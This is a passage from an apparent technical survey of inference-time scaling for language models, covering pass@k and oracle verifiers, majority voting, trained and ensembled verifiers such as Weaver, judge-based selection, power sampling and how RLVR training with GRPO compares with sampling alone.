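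Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed the same samples and found an average success rate of 27% per try. If every problem had that rate, ten tries would include a right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Thousands of extra samples raise coverage mainly by turning up occasional right answers to these problems, but those answers are too rare to win a vote. In Iyengar's analysis the vote stayed near 43%, which leaves a selection gap of about 55 points at 10,000 samples.

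The samples did contain valid solutions for a better selector to find. The original experiment included a check of 105 chains of thought that led to right answers on GSM8K, an easier benchmark, and over 90% were judged valid. Even on the five problems that the model solved in at most a tenth of its tries, 11 of the 15 chains checked were valid. Three of the other four were for a problem with a wrong entry in the answer key. Llama-3-8B-Instruct got credit for matching that entry, while the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct never matched it in 10,000 tries and was marked as failing.

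High coverage on MATH is weak evidence of mathematical ability. Pythia-160M, a very small base model, was right on 0.27% of single tries but reached 57% coverage with 10,000 tries. On CodeContests, where a model has to write a working program, no Pythia model solved any problem, even with 10,000 tries. The researchers suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. But the contrast also fits the earlier calculation that an answer key can supply most of a short answer and almost none of a long program.

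*Large Language Monkeys* is best known for its results on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one try and 56% with 250, at a time when the best single-try system fixed 43%. Five tries with this model also fixed more bugs than one try with GPT-4o, for less than a third of the price. However, the same tests selected the fixes and graded them. A programmer with a new bug report usually has no tests for a fix nobody has written yet, and so could not get these results by sampling alone. For 11.3% of the problems, the same fix could also pass the tests on one run and fail on the next, which gives a system with 250 tries more chances to pass by luck.

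### A trained verifier that extra samples can fool

Voting uses only each sample's final answer, but a trained verifier can also use the reasoning. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built one at OpenAI, described in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They trained a GPT-3 model briefly on GSM8K, drew 100 solutions from it for each training problem, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second model to predict these labels. For each test problem, the system drew 100 solutions and returned the one that the second model scored highest. This improved accuracy about as much as making the generator 30 times larger.

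With models of six billion parameters, accuracy rose as the number of solutions increased to 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that searching longer increases the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier".

An oracle avoids this problem because it never gives a wrong solution a high score. When a verifier makes mistakes and the system returns the top-scoring sample, the success of a large search depends on how accurate the verifier is among its highest scores. Iyengar proves that, as the number of samples grows, accuracy on a problem tends to the share of right answers among the highest-scoring samples. Suppose one sample in a thousand is a wrong solution that scores above every right one. The chance of drawing at least one such solution is 1% with 10 samples, 33% with 400, and 63% with 1,000. More sampling helps at first by adding right solutions,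 but later does harm by adding the rare wrong solution that outscores them.

Some of the verifier's mistakes came from its labels, which marked a solution correct even when flawed reasoning reached the right number. Cobbe and colleagues also found that a small verifier with a large generator did much better than a large verifier with a small generator. They inferred that the verifier may rely on fairly coarse clues instead of checking each solution thoroughly.

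This system uses no answer key for the problems it is tested on, but its verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones using the answer key to about 7,500 training problems. Part of any credit given to the verifier therefore belongs to those answers.

### The limit set by false acceptances

Many verifiers only accept or reject, and for these the earlier formula for self-checking also gives the limit on accuracy. As before, p is the chance that a sample is right, and t and f are the chances that the verifier accepts a right sample and a wrong one. The chance that it accepts a given sample is then

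s = pt + (1 − p)f.

Suppose the system returns the first sample that the verifier accepts, or one of the accepted samples at random. It succeeds if the verifier accepts at least one of the N samples and the returned one is right. Iyengar proves that for independent samples this happens with probability

[pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)] × [1 − (1 − s)^N].

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, but the first doesn't change, so accuracy on the problem can't exceed pt / (pt + (1 − p)f), the share of accepted samples that are right. Drawing more samples makes the verifier more likely to accept one, but it doesn't make an accepted sample more likely to be right.

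For a problem with p = 0.01 and a verifier that accepts every right sample (t = 1), the formula gives these accuracies:

| Samples | Oracle, f = 0 | f = 0.001 | f = 0.01 | f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.5% | 9.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 60.9% | 43.5% | 16.8% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 91.0% | 50.3% | 16.8% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 91.0% | 50.3% | 16.8% |

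With ten samples, a verifier with f = 0.01 performs almost as well as an oracle, and its weakness becomes obvious only in a larger search. A small trial can therefore greatly overstate how well an imperfect verifier will perform at the large sample counts where pass@k scores are highest.

Rejecting correct samples does less damage. If f is zero and the verifier rejects half of the correct samples, the limit is still 100%, but the system needs about twice as many tries. If f is above zero, halving t lowers the limit exactly as much as doubling f.

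### Weak models and incomplete unit tests

The limit matters in practice because people often hope to replace one try by an expensive model with many tries by a cheap one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of simple Python tasks. They used each benchmark's original tests as the verifier, then used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, much larger sets of hidden tests written by other researchers, to check whether the accepted programs really worked.

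Some programs passed the original tests without doing what the task asked. One task, for example, asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A program that also turned decimals into whole numbers passed the original tests, because those tests contained no decimals.

A weak model can't catch up with a strong one, however many tries it gets, if the share of its accepted programs that are right is lower than the strong model's accuracy on one try. Stroebl and colleagues found this for several models compared with a single try by GPT-4o. The weaker a model was on single tries, the larger the share of its accepted programs that failed the hidden tests. Tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect.

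The term "false positive rate" can mean two things here. Stroebl and colleagues focus on the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which falls as models get stronger. Iyengar used their samples to calculate f, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, which rises from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both trends can hold at once. If a weak model is right on 20% of tries with an f of 1.5%, and a strong one is right on 88% with an f of 31%, then about 5.7% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, against 4.1% of the strong model's. The strong model's mistakes pass more often, probably because they are subtler, but it makes far fewer of them.

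An accepted program with a hidden bug may also be worse than no program. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave a system one point for returning a working program, nothing for returning none, and a penalty for returning a faulty one. With a penalty of four points, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even though the score deducted nothing for extra tries. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no tries at all.

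Extra tries become riskier because the easy tasks drop out early. Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a simplified model, fitted to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of success on each try, and the other 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every working program and a quarter of the faulty ones. The chance that an accepted program works then depends on how many tries it took:

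| Try on which a program first passes | Program works | Program is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| First | 84% | 16% |
| Second | 58% | 42% |
| Third | 42% | 58% |
| Fourth | 38% | 62% |

If the penalty for a faulty program equals the reward for a working one, the system should stop after two tries. If the penalty is twice the reward, one try is best, and above about five times the reward, the system shouldn't try at all. With unlimited tries and no penalty, accuracy would rise from 56% to 72%, compared with 100% with an oracle.

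The best number of tries varies widely between models. For the Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models, the share of faulty programs grew more slowly with the number of tries, so longer searches were worthwhile when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their results also depend on tests that people wrote for two old and simple benchmarks. A stricter set of tests would raise the limit for every model. As the earlier calculation showed, the number of tests needed grows much more slowly than the number of samples.

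### Combining many weak verifiers

If one verifier accepts too many wrong answers, several with different weaknesses might do better together. Saad-Falcon and colleagues built a system called Weaver on this idea. They drew 100 responses to each question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and scored them with 33 open reward models and general models acting as judges, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Averaged over four benchmarks, the first sample was right 68.4% of the time, the majority vote 72.2% and Weaver 87.7%, compared with 91.9% for an oracle that always picks a correct response if there is one.

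Weaver's success depends on how it weights the verifiers. Simply averaging the scores of ten highly ranked reward models gave 69.1%, hardly better than taking the first sample. The better verifiers need more weight, but identifying them normally requires an answer key.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues estimate it from how often the verifiers agree. Let π be the share of responses that are right, and let tᵢ and fᵢ be the chances that verifier i accepts a right and a wrong response. If two verifiers make their mistakes independently, then

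P(i and j both accept) = π tᵢ tⱼ + (1 − π) fᵢ fⱼ.

Anyone can measure the left side without knowing which responses are right. The 33 verifiers form 528 pairs but have only 66 unknown rates, so a computer can search for the rates that best fit the observed agreement. The method still needs a small part of the answer key, because it gets the value of π from labels for 1% of the test questions, or about five to ten questions.

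It is doubtful that the judges err independently. Iyengar examined eight of the judge models using data released by the Weaver project. On average, a judge accepted 51% of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems. If the judges erred independently, about 15% of the wrong answers would be accepted by at least six of the eight. The actual share was a third. Many wrong answers are plausible enough to mislead most of the judges, so asking more judges mainly repeats the mistake.

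Whether extra verdicts help therefore depends on the questions. Iyengar compared a single verdict from a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine such verdicts. On MATH-500, accuracy changed by no more than 0.3 points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose by 4.8 points with 64 samples because the majority rejected more wrong answers and accepted more right ones.

Weaver's advantage varies in the same way. When Iyengar returned the response with the highest Weaver score, accuracy on MATH-500 was 86% to 93%, against about 81% for selection by the judges. On GPQA it was about 43%, below the 46% to 49% for a single verdict. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had reported 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of these questions, but they used a newer generator, so the two results don't contradict each other. Still, the results make it risky to assume that a selector will work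 equally well elsewhere. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report that Weaver has trouble with AIMO 2024, a set of very hard competition problems, because so few of the sampled answers are right.

A smaller version of Weaver provides some evidence that its gains don't come simply from consulting larger models that know more than the generator. With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator and no verifier above eight billion parameters, Weaver averaged 70.0%, against 57.2% for the vote. But the generator still had help from many separately trained models, and the credit for this result belongs to all of them together.

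### How much of the oracle's gain a selector recovers

To compare selectors across benchmarks, it helps to express their gains as a share of what an oracle would gain from the same samples. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, call this oracle-gap recovery:

recovery = (system's accuracy − pass@1) / (oracle's accuracy − pass@1).

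A recovery of 0% means that sampling and selecting did no better than a single try, and 100% means that the selector did as well as an oracle. Recovery is negative when the selector does worse than a single try. The table shows recovery calculated from the results of three studies.

| Selector and benchmark | One try | With selector | With oracle | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, MATH, 10,000 samples | 27% | 43% | 98.4% | 22% |
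| Weaver, MATH500 | 78.0% | 93.4% | 98.6% | 75% |
| Weaver, GPQA Diamond | 42.9% | 72.1% | 81.0% | 77% |
| Weaver, MMLU Pro | 69.9% | 90.2% | 92.0% | 92% |
| Sunkaraneni and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 78% |
| Sunkaraneni and colleagues, harder MATH problems | 48.8% | 71.2% | 75.0% | 85% |
| Sunkaraneni and colleagues, hard formal proofs | 19.5% | 25.0% | 32.3% | 43% |

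The newer selectors recover most of the oracle's gain, but partly because the gain is smaller. The vote in the first row was taken over 10,000 samples per problem from a weak model, and many problems had only a few right answers among thousands of wrong ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 software repairs, Sunkaraneni and colleagues drew only eight attempts per task from GPT-5.4 nano, which succeeded on two thirds of single attempts. High recovery under these conditions doesn't show that a selector could find one right answer in a thousand.

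Their selector works in two stages and has no access to the hidden tests. Critics first examine each proposed repair separately and remove those they reject. A judge then compares the remaining repairs in pairs and selects the one with the best record. Pairwise comparison helps most when there are many candidates. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, critics alone recovered less of the gain as the number of samples grew from two to eight, because they increasingly gave several answers the same top score. Pairwise comparison still recovered between 77% and 80% of the gain.

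In theory, a majority vote can make up for a poor judge if the votes are independent. Sunkaraneni and colleagues show that if the judge prefers the right repair to a wrong one with probability 1/2 + σ, a majority of r votes picks the wrong one with probability at most e^(−2rσ²). With σ = 0.09, this bound falls below 1% after 285 votes. But a judge that misreads a repair once is likely to misread it again, much as the judges on MATH-500 shared mistakes. In the SWE-bench experiment, one vote per pair gave 75.48%, three gave 76.16%, and further votes added little.

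Better information helped more than repetition in another experiment. Sunkaraneni and colleagues took a fixed set of repairs from Qwen3.6-27B and had the judge compare them with and without access to the project's code. Access raised the success rate from 67.0% to 69.6% and the recovery from 24% to 40%. Because the repairs were the same in both cases, the 2.6-point gain in success rate comes entirely from the judge's access to the code.

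Even a perfect selector, or oracle, fails on tasks that the generator can never solve. Sunkaraneni and colleagues call these tasks blind spots. In 89% of the SWE-bench tasks that their system failed, none of the eight attempts was a working repair. Doubling the attempts to 16 raised the oracle's score only from 79.0% to 79.2%.

That plateau doesn't prove that the remaining tasks are blind spots. If a model could solve a task once in 10,000 tries, 16 tries would include a success only 0.16% of the time. As Sunkaraneni and colleagues acknowledge, a finite number of samples gives only an upper limit on the share of tasks that a model can never solve. The distinction has little practical importance at these budgets, but it matters to anyone who counts a one-in-10,000 success as an ability of the model.

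### Whether a judge selects or solves

A judge that can recognise the right answer may also be able to work it out. If it does, a system can have high recovery even though the generator's samples contributed nothing, and the credit for solving the problem should go to the judge.

*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tests this on multiple-choice questions about videos. Qwen3.5-27B receives a video and produces eight candidate answers with chains of thought. A second model, the judge, receives the same video and picks one of the eight. In a separate run, the judge answers the same questions without seeing any candidates. The Selection Increment is the judge's accuracy with the candidates minus its accuracy without them.

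The usual way to report such a system is by its margin over the majority vote, and this margin splits neatly into two parts:

margin over the vote = (judge alone − vote) + Selection Increment.

The first part reflects the judge's own ability to answer, and the second reflects what it gains from the candidates. The table shows both parts in percentage points. The judges are the small open model Phi-3.5-V, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

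| Benchmark and judge | Vote | Judge alone minus vote | Selection Increment | Margin over the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-Holmes, Phi-3.5-V | 58.9% | −26.4 | +19.3 | −7.1 |
| Video-Holmes, Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.1% | +0.3 | +2.5 | +2.8 |
| Video-Holmes, GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.9% | −4.8 | +7.9 | +3.1 |
| TempCompass, Muse Spark 1.1 | 79.2% | +9.02 | −1.08 | +7.94 |
| TempCompass, GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.1% | +8.28 | +1.15 | +9.43 |
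| MLVU-Test, Muse Spark 1.1 | 73.2% | −4.87 | +5.68 | +0.81 |
| MLVU-Test, GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.9% | −13.15 | +11.16 | −1.99 |
| VRBench, Muse Spark 1.1 | 91.0% | −6.93 | +3.67 | −3.26 |
| VRBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.9% | −5.58 | +3.96 | −1.62 |

On TempCompass, Muse Spark beats the vote by almost eight points when it selects from Qwen's eight samples. Most of that margin comes from its own ability to answer rather than from skill at selection. It scores about a point higher when it answers alone, so a user would be better off without the samples. GPT-5.6 Sol gains a little from the samples on the same benchmark, but most of its margin also comes from its own ability to answer.

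GPT-5.6 Sol's result on Video-Holmes is a better case for selection. Sol scores 54.1% alone, below the vote's 58.9%, but 62.0% with the candidates. Neither the vote nor the judge reaches that score alone, so the generator and the judge both deserve credit. The margin is fragile, however. A judge sometimes picks a correct option that is not among the eight candidates, and standard scoring still counts it. When *Selecting or Solving?* counts only picks from the candidates and corrects for the number of comparisons, the strongest Video-Holmes margin is no longer statistically significant.

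An oracle would have scored 78.8% on these candidates, nearly 20 points above the vote. The paper is too generous in treating this difference as ability that the generator already has and that is lost in the vote. Each Video-Holmes question has six options, so eight uniform guesses would include the right one 76.7% of the time, almost as often as Qwen's eight samples do. With 16 samples the oracle reaches 82.5%, while 16 guesses would include the right option 94.6% of the time. Qwen's vote shows that it is far from guessing, but finding the right letter among its samples is little evidence that it had worked out the answer.

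The Selection Increment depends heavily on how well the judge performs in the run without candidates, so a large increment isn't a sign of a good judge either. Phi-3.5-V gains 19.3 points from the candidates because it does so badly alone, and it still ends up seven points below the vote. Qwen3.5-27B had the largest increment on Video-Holmes, 28.7 points, when judging its own samples. It scored only 27.7% when it answered directly as a judge, although its sampled chains of thought were right 55.6% of the time.

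Weak judges can also choose for reasons unrelated to the video. Given 48 frames of each video in EgoSchema, another of the benchmarks, Phi-3.5-V picked option A eight percentage points more often than A was correct. The stronger judges stayed within 1.4 points of the true frequency. The preference appeared when Phi-3.5-V replied with only a letter and was not significant when it used the requested answer format.

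## Sampling from the base model without a verifier

Pass@k uses an answer key to find the solutions it credits to a model. A cleaner test of latent ability allows the base model extra computation but gives the system no information about the answer. If the accuracy of a single returned answer still rises, the gain comes from the probabilities the model already assigns and how the sampler uses them. In the earlier notation, the choice J then adds no information about the key A beyond the model and the samples, so I(A; J | Y) = 0. Researchers use the key only to grade the returned answer, as in pass@1.

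Majority vote meets these conditions, but it only works when separate samples can end in the same answer. Power sampling, which Karan and Du (2025) introduced in *Reasoning with Sampling*, works on any text. Yue and colleagues' results suggest that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens the base model's distribution. If so, Karan and Du reasoned, a sampler that sharpens the distribution directly should do about as well.

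### Sharpening whole outputs

Power sampling draws whole outputs in proportion to the model's own probability raised to a power α above one:

π_α(y | x) = P(y | x)^α / Z,

where Z is the sum of P(y′ | x)^α over all possible outputs y′. With α = 4, Karan and Du's usual setting, an output that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

Sampling at a temperature of 1/α applies the same power to one token at a time, so it ignores what is likely to follow. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an imaginary model that has to work out 2 + 2. The model first plans with probability 0.4 or guesses with probability 0.6. It then answers 4 with probability 0.95 if it planned and 0.55 if it guessed, and otherwise answers 5.

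| Output | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 1/4 | Power sampling, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then 4 | 38% | 16.5% | 54.8% |
| Plan, then 5 | 2% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Guess, then 4 | 33% | 57.7% | 31.2% |
| Guess, then 5 | 27% | 25.8% | 14.0% |
| Right answer in total | 71% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

At the low temperature, the model guesses 83.5% of the time, because guessing is the more likely first step. Power sampling favours planning, because the probability after a guess is split between two answers, which makes each complete output that starts with a guess less likely than planning and then answering 4.

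Power sampling favours outputs that the base model already makes probable, whether or not they are correct. In the earlier example, the right answer had a probability of 1% and one wrong answer had 30%. If each answer corresponded to a single text, α = 4 would make the wrong answer 810,000 times as likely as the right one, up from 30 times. Power sampling therefore can't be expected to produce the rare successes that determine pass@1024. It tests the narrower claim that the base model tends to give its correct solutions more probability than its mistakes.

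Power sampling can lower accuracy even when the right answer is the most common one. Suppose ten different texts, each with a probability of 6%, lead to the right answer, and four texts, each with a probability of 10%, lead to a wrong one. Ordinary sampling is right 60% of the time, but power sampling is right only about 24% of the time because it favors the most probable individual texts rather than the most probable answer.

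### How the sampler rewrites its own text

Nobody can compute Z, since the sum covers every possible output. Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs, and Z cancels out of that ratio. Their procedure builds an answer in blocks:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at temperature 1/4.
2. The sampler picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
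3. The sampler replaces the current text y with the new version y′ with probability

   min{1, [P(y′ | x)^α · q(y | y′)] / [P(y | x)^α · q(y′ | y)]},

   where q(y′ | y) is the chance of proposing y′ when the current text is y. Otherwise it keeps y.
4. After ten such attempts, the model writes the next block. Later rewrites can still reach back into earlier blocks.

The q terms correct for the low-temperature model proposing some texts more often than others. In the 2 + 2 example, suppose every rewrite starts from the first step, so 83.5% of the proposals are guesses. The sampler always accepts a change from a guess to a plan, but accepts a change from a plan to a guess only about 16% of the time. After many proposals, the text is a plan 55% of the time, as the power distribution requires.

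The acceptance rule is technically a verifier, but it uses only the probabilities of the model that wrote the text. *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) shows for a related sampler that scoring proposals written at temperature 1/α amounts to favouring texts in which the model was confident about each next token, and the same algebra applies here.

### Results against a trained model

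Karan and Du compared power sampling with versions of the same models trained with GRPO on MATH problems. Each method returned one answer per problem.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 1/4 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
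| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

On MATH500, power sampling recovers 86% to 87% of the gain from GRPO for the two Qwen models. Lowering the temperature alone recovers 67% and 54%, so most of power sampling's improvement doesn't require the more elaborate sampler.

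Power sampling beats GRPO on HumanEval, but the GRPO training covered only mathematics, so the comparison also tests how well that training transfers to code. The 60-point lead for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct is weak evidence for power sampling, because GRPO barely improved this model on MATH500 and made it worse at programming. Phi was also already instruction-tuned, so it isn't strictly a base model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model judges replies to 805 general requests, power sampling scored slightly above GRPO for all three models.

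The sampler generates roughly N·T/(4B) times as many tokens as a single answer of T tokens, where B is the block size and N is the number of rewrites per block. For the average MATH500 answer of 679 tokens, the factor is 8.84. It grows in proportion to answer length, so with the same settings it would be about 85 for an answer of 6,500 tokens.

Ji and colleagues found that a majority vote over 16 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 78.9% of MATH500 correctly, more than power sampling or GRPO. With Qwen2.5-7B, the vote reached 67.0%, less than power sampling. So the evidence for unused ability on MATH500 doesn't depend on one sampler.

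### Cheaper samplers and a model trained to imitate one

Ji and colleagues avoid repeated rewriting by looking ahead. They prove that a token's weight under the power distribution is its weight at temperature 1/α multiplied by a factor that depends on what can follow it. This factor is the sum, over all continuations, of each continuation's probability raised to the power α. In the 2 + 2 example, it is about 0.81 after planning and 0.13 after guessing, which is enough to reverse the preference for guessing. The sampler estimates the factor from eight trial continuations for each of eight candidates. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this cut the time per problem from 2.5 minutes to 0.22 minutes, with slightly higher accuracy than the original procedure. On a DeepSeek model that had already undergone GRPO, the method added only one to three points, as one would expect if training had already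 done much of the sharpening.

In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the rewriting but concentrate it where the model was uncertain about the next token. Their sampler skips blocks where the model was nearly certain throughout. It ran up to 12.6 times as fast as their own implementation of Karan and Du's procedure.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues run the search only during training. The model being trained writes 16 candidate answers in parallel, and a frozen copy of the original model scores them after every 64 tokens. When the scores become too uneven, the procedure drops weak candidates and copies strong ones. Training then makes the better-scoring answers more probable. The researchers used GSM8K questions without the answers. They credit Tomihari and Sato with an earlier method that trained a model on the output of a power sampler.

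On 250 MATH500 problems, the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 66.8% with one answer at temperature 1/4 and 79.2% with the 16-candidate sampler. After training, it scored 78.4% with one answer, a gain 94% as large as the sampler's. The training shifts credit from the search to the model, much as RLVR does, but without using an answer key to supply the reward. Training only on mathematics also raised HumanEval scores by 3.5 to 5.3 points across four models.

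The comparison with GRPO is less decisive. After the same number of training steps from Qwen3-8B-Base, the method scored 3.8 points higher than GRPO on MATH500, 4.0 on GSM8K and 5.4 on AIME. Each lead is less than two standard errors, and the GRPO run was small. In 39% of its groups, all the sampled answers received the same reward, so GRPO learned nothing from those groups. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues don't claim that their method should replace RLVR. Applying it after GRPO improved a Qwen2.5-Math-7B checkpoint by 9.3 points on MATH500.

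Some of the gain in ordinary sampling also needs no training. At temperature 1, training raised Qwen3-8B-Base's MATH500 score from 65.5% to 78.25%, but lowering the temperature of the untrained model raised its score by 13.0 points, to about the same level. The result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is stronger because both single-answer scores use the low temperature.

### Whether the power distribution explains the gains

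In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue that these samplers don't reach the power distribution with realistic amounts of computation. In their tests, the samplers mostly kept the most probable candidates and discarded the rest. Changing α made little difference to the output of the parallel sampler that Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues build on.

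A much simpler search did almost as well. It runs 16 low-temperature samples in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable partial answers and copies them. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, it scored 70.0%, compared with 70.6% for the parallel power sampler and 63.1% for a single low-temperature sample. Choosing the finished answer with the highest average log-probability per token scored 67.2%; Chen and colleagues had tried the same rule with Codex-S.

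Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the power distribution directly. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short answers. Each additional token lowers a text's probability, so long solutions are at a disadvantage. A 600-token solution with a typical token probability of 95% has a total probability of about 4 in 100 trillion, while a ten-token guess with a typical token probability of 50% has a total probability of about one in a thousand. Raising both totals to the fourth power makes the difference far larger.

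Instruction-tuned models kept their responses to a reasonable length. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 78.4% on MATH500, compared with 75.4% at low temperature, and 41.0% on GPQA, compared with 35.1%. The trained version of Phi-3.5-mini-instruct scored 43.6% on MATH500, three points below the parallel sampler.

Power sampling on base models seems to work partly because it doesn't reach its stated target. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues' method includes a correction that stops a candidate from gaining an advantage by ending early, which may explain why their models avoided the collapse. This criticism weakens the idea that π_α itself describes what the model knows, but the evidence for latent ability still holds, since the simpler search also uses only the model's own probabilities.

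### Harder problems and borrowed tokens

MATH500 is easy enough that many correct solutions are among a model's more probable outputs. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used harder problems, the 120 from the AIME competitions of 2022 to 2025. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on the mathematics problems in DAPO-Math-17k, after removing duplicates of problems from AIME 2022 and 2023. Training raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%, averaged over 16 samples per problem. They then changed how the base model generated text and measured how much of this gain each change recovered.

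Power sampling with Karan and Du's α and number of rewrites did not consistently help. It scored 9.58% on AIME24 and 13.75% on AIME25, while greedy decoding scored 16.67% and 13.33% and the trained model scored about 23% on both. For Qwen3-8B-Base, power sampling scored below greedy decoding in both years. Every method had a limit of 8,192 tokens. The sampler handled long answers poorly, with the share of AIME responses lacking a final answer rising from 12.2% to 22.4% and more responses ending in repetition. This sampler therefore failed on AIME, but the results don't settle whether a better one could succeed with the same probabilities.

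Power sampling raised MATH-500 scores by 2.4 to 3.5 points across two Qwen3 models and Llama-3.2-3B, but this was only 18% to 27% of the gain from GRPO. Karan and Du found 86% to 87%. The difference may have several causes, including different models and training. Zhang and colleagues also sampled their baseline at temperature 0.6 instead of 1, so it already included some of the benefit of sharpening. With eight tries per problem, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 400 of the 500 problems using power sampling and 408 using ordinary sampling, so power sampling did not expand the range of problems it could solve.

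Zhang and colleagues recovered far more by combining the two models. At each step, the system compares the models' most probable next tokens. If the tokens differ, it uses the trained model's token, and otherwise it samples from the base model. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens.

| Method, 120 AIME problems | pass@1 | Share of GRPO's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 0% |
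| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| Same start, then the base model's top token wherever the models disagree | 14.74% | 51% |
| Trained model's top token wherever the models disagree | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.32% | 100% |

The third row separates the effect of choosing a top token from the effect of choosing the trained model's token, and most of the remaining gain comes from choosing the trained model's token. The trained model writes "Wait" almost six times per response, but forcing the base model to write it at fixed kinds of positions lowered the base model's accuracy to 4.48%.

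The combined system's answers average 6,217 tokens, so the trained model's 4% share is about 250 tokens per answer. The trained model also determines where to intervene, and it learned to make these choices from an answer key. The experiment shows that the base model can write the other 96% of a successful solution, but not that it could have made the decisive choices alone. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results can't settle whether RLVR creates solutions unavailable to the base model.

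Starting every response with the single word "Alright" gives better evidence of latent ability. This recovers about a third of the gain, and one word used for all 120 problems can't contain their answers. But the researchers found the word by looking at how the trained model begins its responses, so even this small intervention depends on earlier training with a verifier.

### Tuning a sampler on benchmark scores

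A sampler that runs without access to the answers can still benefit from an answer key if researchers choose its settings by their benchmark scores. Karan and Du found that α = 4 gave the highest accuracy on MATH500, one of the benchmarks in their main comparison. They also raised the proposal temperature for AlpacaEval because this improved the score.

Choosing among N options conveys at most log₂ N bits, so choosing one of four settings for a whole benchmark conveys at most two bits. Using an answer key to choose among 16 samples for each of 500 problems can convey four bits per problem, or 2,000 in total. Tuning a few settings therefore can't supply the answers, and it isn't equivalent to using an oracle verifier.

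Tuning can still exaggerate the gain, because the best of several noisy scores is likely to be a lucky one. If four settings are equally good and repeated runs have a standard deviation of two points, the highest of four independent scores will exceed the true accuracy by about two points on average. Guo and colleagues tried four uncertainty thresholds on each test benchmark and reported the best result. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, their sampler scored 4.9 points higher than the original on HumanEval and 3.5 points higher on GPQA. When they repeated the comparison with eight random seeds, only the smaller gain on MATH500 was statistically significant, and the two methods performed about equally on HumanEval and GPQA.

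Karan and Du's choice of α is less worrying, since accuracy changed little once α reached 2 and the same value helped on other tasks and models. The distillation method is more sensitive, because the right strength for one of its training terms varies between models. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues predict that strength from how much a lower temperature improves the model's MATH500 score. Measuring this improvement requires graded answers. Without that term, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 4.75 points on MATH500.

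Choosing the settings on separate problems prevents lucky tuning, but power sampling can still produce solutions that the model memorized in pretraining, since the model gives them a high probability.

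## How training with a verifier changes what the model does alone

Power sampling leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Like best-of-N, RLVR samples outputs and favours the ones a verifier accepts, but it also updates the parameters to make such outputs more likely. The trained model then answers in one try without a verifier.

### One group of eight samples

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a training question and two of them match the answer key. The verifier gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. GRPO converts each reward rᵢ into an advantage, which compares a sample with the rest of its group:

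Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.

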